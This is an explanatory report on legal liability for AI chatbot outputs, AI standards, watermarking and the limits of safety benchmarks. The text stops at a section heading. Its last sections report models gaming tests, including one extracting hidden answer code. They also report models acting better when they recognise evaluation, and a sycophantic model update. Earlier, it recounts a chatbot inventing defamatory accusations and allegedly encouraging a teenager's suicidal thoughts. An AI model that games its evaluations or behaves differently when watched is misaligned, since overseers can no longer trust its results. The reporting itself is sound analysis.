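OpenAI's warnings helped it in the American case *Walters v. OpenAI*. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

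*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out three independent grounds for the decision. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the text as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it knew the text was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, as the stricter test for public figures requires. He also had no damages to recover.

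The warnings mattered most to the first ground. The judge found that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl about inaccuracies, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). An OpenAI filing published by Law360 describes a notice directly below the box where users type, and terms that told users to verify any text before publishing it. Walters had accepted those terms too, but the judge relied on Riehl's understanding of the text, and none of the three grounds was that Walters had waived his claim.

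Walters had objected that this would let anyone escape liability with enough disclaimers. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by admitting that it may not be true. The objection has force, but this case was a poor test of it. Riehl admitted that he had not believed the output, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes, and there was little evidence that it had spread. The ruling is much less reassuring for a provider if a reader believes the accusation and repeats it. Tedone adds that readers' scepticism may become harder to assume as people come to trust these systems more.

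A German court reached a very different result in May 2026. The case concerned AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. In January, searches for a publisher's name plus the German word for a scam produced summaries that falsely linked two Munich publishing companies to subscription traps and other dubious practices. Google's autocomplete suggested the query, which Google did not contest.

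According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the companies wrote to Google to complain on February 2, and Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address. They resubmitted the complaint through an online form, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. A similar summary had still appeared on February 10. Google argued that, as a search engine operator, it had to act only once it learned of an obvious violation.

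The court instead held Google directly liable and prohibited it from repeating most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 per breach. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons: the summaries were in Google's own words, they made claims found in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would leave victims without a remedy. The court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the results. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) notes that an invented claim is hard to check when no linked page contains it.

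The contrast with *Walters* comes partly from the remedy. Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault, whereas a German court can order a defendant to stop making a false statement without finding carelessness. The Munich ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Google has announced an appeal. On June 1 a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial communication. The court emphasised that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). That case involved trademark and unfair competition law, so the two rulings don't directly conflict, but another German court could follow either approach.

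### Song lyrics

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced largely word for word. OpenAI argued that users were responsible because ChatGPT produces lyrics only when someone asks for them. On November 11, 2025, a Munich court ruled that "the defendants, not the users, are responsible for this" (translation quoted in Euronews, 2025).

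The court held OpenAI responsible for the text, rather than its users, because simple prompts had been enough to produce it. According to the press release reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, OpenAI had far more influence over the text than the person who typed the request, because it had chosen the training data and designed and trained the models. The result might be different if a user pasted in half a song or used a jailbreak to get the rest. Terms that make users responsible for infringement could not have defeated the claim, because GEMA had not agreed to them.

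GEMA won an injunction, a right to information and damages against OpenAI. It lost only a claim that OpenAI had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court also held that the models contained copies of the lyrics because they had memorised them. A filter can block the lyrics in replies, but it can't remove those copies from the model. Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court* suggests that a developer may need licences or retraining as well as filters. The judgment is not final, and HLC's case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists it as pending before the higher court in Munich.

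### A legal duty to keep filters running

In a similar American case, Anthropic agreed to keep its filters before any court had ruled on whether its outputs were unlawful. The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued the company in 2023 over lyrics in Claude's training data and replies. They asked Judge Eumi Lee to order Anthropic to keep its existing safeguards and stop training on their lyrics while the case continued.

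The two sides settled the first request at the end of December 2024, and Lee approved their agreement in early January 2025. Anthropic agreed to keep its "already implemented Guardrails" against reproducing the publishers' lyrics and to apply them to future models, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation* (2024) describes. If the publishers think the guardrails are failing, they can notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must then investigate promptly and either explain what it will do or say clearly that it won't act, according to PPC Land's *Concord Music and Anthropic reach partial agreement in copyright infringement case*.

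This legally obliged Anthropic to keep a filter it could otherwise have switched off. Under Microsoft's copyright commitment, by comparison, a customer who disables a filter only risks losing an indemnity. The undertaking is modest because it preserves Anthropic's existing guardrails instead of setting a maximum error rate, and it protects only these publishers' songs. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing. It had described any past failures as a "bug" in a filing quoted in TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*.

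Lee refused the request about training in March 2025. She also dismissed the claim that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringement, because the publishers had not shown that any outside user had generated their lyrics or that Anthropic knew of it (Loeb & Loeb, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, 2025). The publishers amended their complaint, and in October she let the claim proceed. Loeb & Loeb explain that the amended complaint relied on allegations about the guardrails to show Anthropic's knowledge. Presumably a company would not build filters against copied lyrics unless it knew that people were asking for them.

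Guardrails can therefore count against the company that installs them, but they can also count in its favour. In *Walters*, the judge cited OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, along with its warnings, in finding no negligence. A provider would be unwise to remove its filters to seem ignorant, especially now that the publishers have put it on notice.

In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs in training and in outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic asked her to find fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. She heard arguments on October 21 but did not rule, and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a second hearing, on October 30, she called Anthropic's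 arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs in dispute. On November 4 a judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 other songs but allowed the publishers to amend them.

A court can also impose a control to protect someone who has never used the service. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, fearing that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI had already suspended the man's account, and a California judge ordered the company to keep it locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

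### Self-harm and the user's own breach

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from confiding in them. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations.

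In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described risk factors going back years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In its court filing, OpenAI also argued that Raine had broken its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had designed it to work.

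The terms are a weak defence if they operate only as a contract. California generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and a wrongful-death claim belongs to the parents, who did not use the account. The terms may matter more to a survival claim, which the estate brings in the dead person's place.

OpenAI can also argue that misuse contributed to the death, even if its terms aren't binding. The family can answer that a distressed teenager was a foreseeable user, and that a written ban on discussing self-harm means little if the product keeps replying. The outcome will depend heavily on the chat records and expert evidence about causation.

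A California court has since coordinated the Raine case with other lawsuits under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The motion for coordination covered eight cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In April, a federal judge refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a separate lawsuit over a death, while the state cases continued.

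An earlier lawsuit against Character Technologies, which runs a service for chatting with fictional characters, might have set a precedent. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that a judge allowed claims about the product's design and lack of warnings to proceed in May 2025, but the parties settled before a decision on the merits.

Government lawsuits avoid some of the contractual obstacles. A state has not accepted ChatGPT's terms, so an arbitration clause in them would not normally bind it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states announced lawsuits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and that many of the claims resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta.

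### Europe's new rules on defective software

For many injuries in the European Union, legislation already determines whether a disclaimer is valid. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they took reasonable care. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use online. Manufacturers cannot exclude or limit this liability to the injured person by contract, and the directive's preamble adds that a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

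An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person has shown that it is likely.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, damaged reputations or copied works. It would therefore exclude Moffatt's overpayment, the Munich publishers' complaint and GEMA's lyrics, but it might cover a European case resembling *Raine*.

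Such a case would be difficult because the preamble also excludes mere information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider could argue that a chatbot's reply is mere information too. The injured person would respond that the defect is in the software that generated the reply. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments under the new directive.

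A court may still reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. A deployer and a provider can also divide the cost by contract, as long as this doesn't reduce what the victim receives. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which may protect some developers of open-weight models but not a business that sells a chatbot built on one.

The new directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, although a substantial software update can count as a new product. Member states must pass the necessary national laws by the same date. An EU directive binds governments, not private companies directly, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on its existing law. Courts would interpret that law in line with the new directive where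 the law's wording allows. A furniture shop that sells in several countries should therefore check the law in each.

### How little is settled

Warnings clearly helped to defeat a claim only in *Walters*, where the one known reader had not believed the accusation. Air Canada failed to prove its contractual defence, and OpenAI could not shift responsibility for the lyrics to its users. The defence that Raine breached the terms has not yet been tested at trial.

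Of the AI-output lawsuits described here, only *Moffatt* and *Walters* appear to have ended in a final decision. *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision and *Walters* a trial-court ruling, so neither sets a binding precedent. A clear warning beside its chatbot may still help the furniture shop, particularly against a claim by a customer who read the warning and had reason to doubt the answer. It would help little against a claim by the carpenter if the customer believed the accusation and told the neighbours.

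## What do standards require of outputs, and what makes them binding?

If the carpenter sues for negligence, the court will ask what a careful company would have done to stop its chatbot from inventing a criminal record. Published standards are one place to look for an answer. Most AI standards are voluntary, and they cover very different things.

| Type | Example | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Process standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI systems |
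| Code of practice | EU code for general-purpose models | Commitments that help a provider comply with a law |
| Output threshold | China's GB/T 45654-2025 | The share of test answers that must be acceptable |
| Labelling rule | EU code on marking AI content | How to identify generated content |

### Processes without limits on outputs

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. An organisation that follows it assesses the risks of its AI systems, considers their effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. It can then pay an independent auditor to certify that it meets the standard.

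One control requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates an AI system, and to specify the criteria for using those measures. Suppose one provider tests each new model on 500 customer questions and releases it if 80% of the answers are correct, while a rival uses the same procedure with a pass mark of 99%. Both can satisfy the control if they run the tests and keep the records. An auditor might object that 80% is too low given the provider's own risk assessment, but the standard contains no figure. A furniture shop that sees the certificate in a supplier's bid can conclude that the supplier has a testing process, but it has to ask for the results to learn how often the model is right.

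The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary and offers no certificate. It groups its advice under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists twelve risks and about 200 suggested actions. One action is to check the sources and citations in a model's outputs before launch and during use, but the profile doesn't specify what share of the citations must be correct.

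Industries have written similar guidance for themselves. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) draws on more than thirty ways its members use generative AI. It groups these uses into seven categories, matches them with ten common risks, such as invented facts and too little human oversight, and proposes guardrails for each risk. Banks choose among the guardrails according to how risky their own use is.

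ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out numerical limits for a good reason. It applies equally to a hospital's diagnostic system and a shop's chatbot, so any single error rate would be too lax for the hospital or needlessly strict for the shop.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to have a policy for complying with copyright law. A code of practice explains what such a policy should contain. Its copyright chapter, by Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*, mostly deals with collecting training data and handling complaints, but Measure 1.4 concerns outputs. Signatories commit to do two things:

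- put in place "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way
- prohibit infringing uses in their acceptable use policy or terms, or, for open-source models, warn users of the prohibition in the documentation

Both commitments apply whether the provider uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another company. A provider therefore can't meet the measure just by making users responsible for infringement. The terms can also cover what a filter can't detect, such as whether a user has a licence to reprint a song's lyrics.

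The code doesn't define "appropriate and proportionate" with an error rate, so two providers whose filters miss very different amounts of copied text could both claim to comply. Signatories are still comparing methods. Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions* describes a meeting where they discussed measures at every stage, from data selection to deployment.

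According to Communia (2025), an association that promotes the public domain, the final version also dropped a measure against memorisation, in which a model retains training text in its parameters, leaving only the safeguards on outputs. Under the Munich court's later reasoning in the GEMA case, a provider could block every lyric and fulfil Measure 1.4 but still infringe copyright through the copies in its model. The code allows for this, stating that adherence "does not constitute compliance" with copyright law. Adherence is also not conclusive evidence that a provider complies with the AI Act.

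### China's pass marks

China's standard for generative AI services does set numbers. GB/T 45654-2025, or the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. In the English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the tests are:

| Purpose of the questions | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum random sample | Result needed |
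|---|---|---|---|
| Check for unsafe content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Check that the model refuses when it should | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Check that the model answers when it should | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

In the first test, an answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, discrimination, defamation and infringing intellectual property. The question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks concerning political and other prohibited content or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the others. The provider must update it at least monthly. People mark one sample of answers and software marks another, and at least 90% of the answers in each sample must be acceptable. A model can therefore pass with 100 unacceptable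 answers in a sample of the smallest permitted size.

The 90% applies to what the standard calls model-generated content, meaning text straight from the model before any other processing. An output filter therefore can't help a model pass, though the provider may still need one. For the same reason, users of a service with good filters should see fewer bad answers than the test result suggests. The questions also concentrate on the listed risks, so a 10% failure rate in the test doesn't predict the failure rate in ordinary conversations.

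The third test limits over-blocking. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroes, as well as subjects such as gender and health, so a chatbot that refused to discuss politics at all would fail. Answers to history questions must still avoid harming the national image.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an earlier document from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, used the same figures. It listed the two refusal rates as requirements, but the 2025 standard moves them to an appendix marked "for reference" and keeps the 90% rate in the main text. The 2024 document also suggested suspending users after three consecutive illegal or harmful inputs, or five in a day. Under the new standard, each service sets its own limit and announces it.

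### Signed records and watermarks

Labelling rules require disclosure of where content came from and leave the content itself unchanged. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes marking, which embeds a signal that software can detect, from labelling, which adds a notice that people can see.

Signed provenance data is a record attached to a file. The leading format is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. When an image generator makes a picture, it writes a record that identifies the image as AI-generated. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image data, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature with a matching public key. If someone has edited the picture or the record without signing a new one, the check fails. But a screenshot of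 the picture carries no record, and many websites remove the record when they process an upload.

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive copying. For images, software makes small changes to the pixels that people can't see. For text, it changes how the model chooses tokens. In a method that researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before each token. The software adds a little to the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often. A detector with the key counts the green tokens and calculates

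z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

Here n is the number of tokens, g is the number of green tokens, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token product description contains 130 green tokens, where chance would give about 100. Then z is 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts of that length would contain that many. A 20-token chat reply with the same proportion, 13 green tokens, would not be enough to establish that the text was watermarked, because chance produces at least that many 13% of the time.

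This kind of watermark can also affect accuracy. When the prompt includes the returns page, the furniture shop's chatbot gives the correct period, 14 days, 98% of the time. If only "30" is on the green list and the watermark adds 2 to the score for "30", the chatbot's accuracy falls to 88%. Other designs avoid this by using the key to generate the random numbers for the weighted lottery, which leaves each token's overall probability unchanged. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts reject claims that watermarking degrades AI writing.

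*What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* (Southern, 2026) explains that a watermark can indicate that a particular model wrote a text, but that its absence does not show that a person did. The text may come from an unmarked model, or someone may have rewritten it.

### Labelling rules in Europe and China

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has required providers of generative systems to mark their outputs in a form that machines can detect. Systems already on the market had until December 2. The Act also makes deployers disclose deepfakes, as well as some generated text on matters of public interest. A second voluntary code, published in June 2026, sets out how to do this.

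According to the news-industry standards body IPTC (2026), the code requires providers to attach signed metadata and add an invisible watermark, so that one may survive if the other is lost. IPTC believes that only C2PA currently fits the code's description of the metadata, although the code doesn't name it. Providers must also preserve marks on files that users upload for editing, offer the public a free way to detect their marks, and include in their terms a ban on stripping the metadata. Someone with a suspicious picture currently has to try each company's detector in turn, but by February 2, 2027, signatories must have a system that directs the query to the right one.

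Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes how one signatory plans to comply. Claude models launched since August 2 are to put watermarks in text and signed metadata in files where possible, and Anthropic is working on marking the output of its older models. The marks will apply worldwide, so a European rule will affect text that customers outside Europe receive.

The deployer is responsible for the visible labels. The furniture shop might generate a realistic photograph of one of its sofas in a living room that doesn't exist. DLA Piper reads the test for a deepfake as whether a reasonable viewer might think the content could be real, so the shop should probably label the picture. A picture of a sofa that defies the laws of physics would need no label. Both pictures would carry the hidden mark, but it would mean nothing to most shoppers. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content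 Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a provider can comply fully with the marking rule while someone who receives the image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

China requires more of platforms. Under rules in force since September 2025, providers must add visible labels to many kinds of generated content and hidden labels to the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing, they must mark the content as possibly generated when the user declares that AI made it, or as suspected of being generated when the platform only detects signs of AI. Users can ask a provider for content without a visible label, but they must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

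### How often labels reach the viewer

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tested whether platforms label AI content as they promised. In an audit reported in October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, but the results were still inconsistent. According to IPTC, one cause is that Meta's image generator marked its pictures with a tag in an older metadata format, while OpenAI and Google used C2PA. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of Meta's pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. So a label can fail to appear even when the mark is intact, because the platform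 doesn't check for that kind of mark.

In August 2026 Indicator also looked for detection tools from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them. Most of this evidence predates the European marking duty, and none of it covers the period since December 2, when the duty began to apply to older systems. It also comes from one publication's tests of a few platforms, so the exact percentages matter less than the repeated finding that promised labels often don't appear.

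Platforms are trying other methods. X is testing software that detects and tags posts that may be AI-generated (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*), and Instagram is giving creators more of the responsibility for labeling (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Detection software needs no embedded mark but can mistake real photographs for generated ones. When labeling is left to creators, a person who wants to deceive viewers has little reason to declare that a picture is fake.

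### How a voluntary standard gains force

A legislature can attach consequences to a standard without making it compulsory. China's "GB/T" prefix marks a standard as recommended rather than mandatory. But rules from 2023 require providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion to file those services with the authorities. Under the 2024 document, providers were to test themselves against its requirements and submit the report when they filed. The 2025 standard also supports the filing process, so a provider that wants to launch such a service can hardly ignore it. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the intense competition among Chinese AI companies.

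The European codes give companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign is still subject to the Act and has to show compliance in some other way. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a page of questions and answers, says signatories of the marking code will have more predictability because enforcement will focus on whether they follow it. By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed. The European Commission (2026) now lists 95 signatories for the providers' section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 192 for the deployers' section.

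Some lawyers think this puts too much pressure on companies that don't sign. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports their argument that the general-purpose code has become a quasi-regulatory framework. For example, an earlier draft asked for reasonable efforts to avoid websites that infringe copyright, while the final version requires signatories to exclude them. Meta refused to sign that code in July 2025, although it later signed the one on marking. A company can therefore refuse, but it then has to work out its own way to satisfy the regulator.

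Texas has made following NIST's voluntary guidance part of a possible legal defence. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, can protect a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar recognised framework.

A buyer can make a standard binding by requiring it in a contract. If the furniture shop's supplier promises to keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the length of the agreement, losing the certificate breaks the contract, even if the chatbot has never made a mistake. But that promise covers only the certificate, so the supplier doesn't break it when the chatbot wrongly tells a thousand customers that they have 30 days. A shop that cares about wrong answers should also write an accuracy figure and a test into the contract.

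Courts can use a standard as evidence of reasonable care, so following recognised practice helps a company argue that it was careful, and ignoring a well-known precaution makes that harder. In *Walters*, OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors helped it defeat the claim of negligence. But following common practice doesn't guarantee success. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but the court decided that the whole industry had been too slow to adopt them. A provider that met every item in the NIST profile could lose in the same way if it didn't use a cheap and effective filter that was available.

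### Europe's unfinished standards

Harmonised standards have a stronger legal effect than any of these codes. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may choose another method, but then it has to prove that its method is good enough.

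For the AI Act, these standards are mainly meant to support the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for loans. The Commission requested them in 2023 from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The first draft released for public comment that month, prEN 18286, covers quality management. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create the same presumption, partly because that standard is built around an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

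The delay left companies facing legal duties without standards showing how to comply, so the EU postponed the duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved the start date for uses such as recruitment and credit from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, the amendment moved the start date from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The National Law Review reported both new dates when the amendment took effect.

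The furniture shop's customer chatbot is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the postponement changes little for it. If the shop also used a model to rank job applicants, it would have until December 2027 to meet the deployer's duties for that system.

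## Does meeting a standard show that outputs are safe?

Suppose the furniture shop's supplier passes a test of 1,000 questions with no bad answers. The shop still can't conclude that the chatbot never gives bad answers, because a sample of that size will often miss a rare fault.

### What a clean sample can prove

If the chatbot fails on a share p of all questions, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen questions reveal no failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

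(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A chatbot that fails 0.3% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one in twenty tests of 1,000 answers. After a perfect score, the supplier can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 0.3%, but at that rate a million replies would include about 3,000 bad ones. For a sample of n answers with no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. A single failure in the 1,000 answers raises the limit from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

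Chance also affects tests with a lower pass mark. China's standard requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable. If each sample contained 1,000 answers, a model whose true rate is 89% would pass about one time in six, so a provider that kept drawing new samples would eventually pass.

The calculation assumes that the test questions are independent and resemble the ones customers ask. Suppose 5% of customers' questions are about gifts, which the test left out, and the chatbot gets a fifth of those wrong. Its failure rate in use is then at least 1%, more than three times the limit that the clean test seemed to establish.

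It also assumes that the marker notices every failure. If the marker catches only 80% of them, the limit after a clean test rises from 0.3% to 0.37%. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, describes both problems in tests on questions from refugees and asylum seekers. Automated judges scored identical English and Farsi policies differently, and they often approved answers whose facts they could not check. A judge with access to tools such as web search found a factual error in one answer and downgraded it from a pass to borderline, but tools left the verdict unchanged in 90% of comparisons.

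Amer and colleagues ask anyone who offers an assurance to distinguish between proved guarantees, measured reliability and untested expectations. The shop's clean test measured reliability on the kinds of question it included, but it didn't cover gifts, so the supplier has only an untested expectation about those questions.

### How AILuminate grades a model

AILuminate is a widely used safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that tests AI systems. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 1.0, which covers twelve categories of hazard and has 24,000 prompts per language. Developers can practise on half of them, and MLCommons keeps the other 12,000 private for the official test. Several evaluator models judge whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules.

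The grade depends mostly on how a system compares with a reference system. The figures in the last column below apply if the reference breaks the rules in 1% of its responses, or 120 out of 12,000.

| Grade | Share of violating responses | Violations in 12,000, in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | More than 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times, up to 3 times | 181 to 360 |
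| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 60 to 180 |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | 12 to 59 |
| Excellent | Below 0.1%, whatever the reference does | Fewer than 12 |

A system graded "Good" can produce up to 1.5 times as many violations as the reference. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade indicates relatively low risk within the tested scope, not an absence of risk. The benchmark tests only single prompts and responses, so it excludes faults that develop over a long conversation. A polite but false promise about returns would probably not count as a violation either.

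Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, which in this example means at most 180 violations in 12,000. When testers used adversarial prompts, safety performance fell for every model tested. A buyer can't easily look up how far it fell for a particular product, because the jailbreak version of AILuminate is still a draft that focuses on open-weight models and doesn't name them.

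The published grades are also incomplete. In the French results, MLCommons left out systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA because their providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be omitted. It gave "Good" to two small open models, Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 Mini, both without external filters. These results are for models from early 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

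### How a pass can mislead

A developer can train a model to do well on a test without making it safer elsewhere. The 12,000 practice prompts in AILuminate make this easier, since they resemble the private ones. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that MLCommons has reserve prompts to rotate into the test. It also quotes Google DeepMind staff on a method of testing models without revealing the evaluator's prompts to Google. Hidden prompts prevent memorisation, but a model can still learn the general style of a safety test. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

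Some models also exploit the test itself. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts:

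| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The test measured capability rather than safety, but an automated safety score could be just as sensitive to cheating.

A pass can also become outdated when the provider updates the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in the company's automated tests and in a trial with some users. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Outside testers may not get to check the last changes. For example, the UK AI Security Institute could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards. A grade applies to the version the testers used, and a shop whose supplier updates the chatbot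 automatically may be running a different one.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI on how awareness of testing and oversight affects models' behaviour. In a 2025 experiment by the two organisations, training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 secretly broke rules from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. The trained model also reasoned more often that it was in a test, and models that reasoned this way broke fewer rules, so at least some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

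A test that finds very little misbehaviour could even be a bad sign. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. That worry is reasonable for models that have a lot of information about how developers test them, but it makes good results hard to interpret, because a model that had really improved would produce the same results.

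### Whether certification changes results

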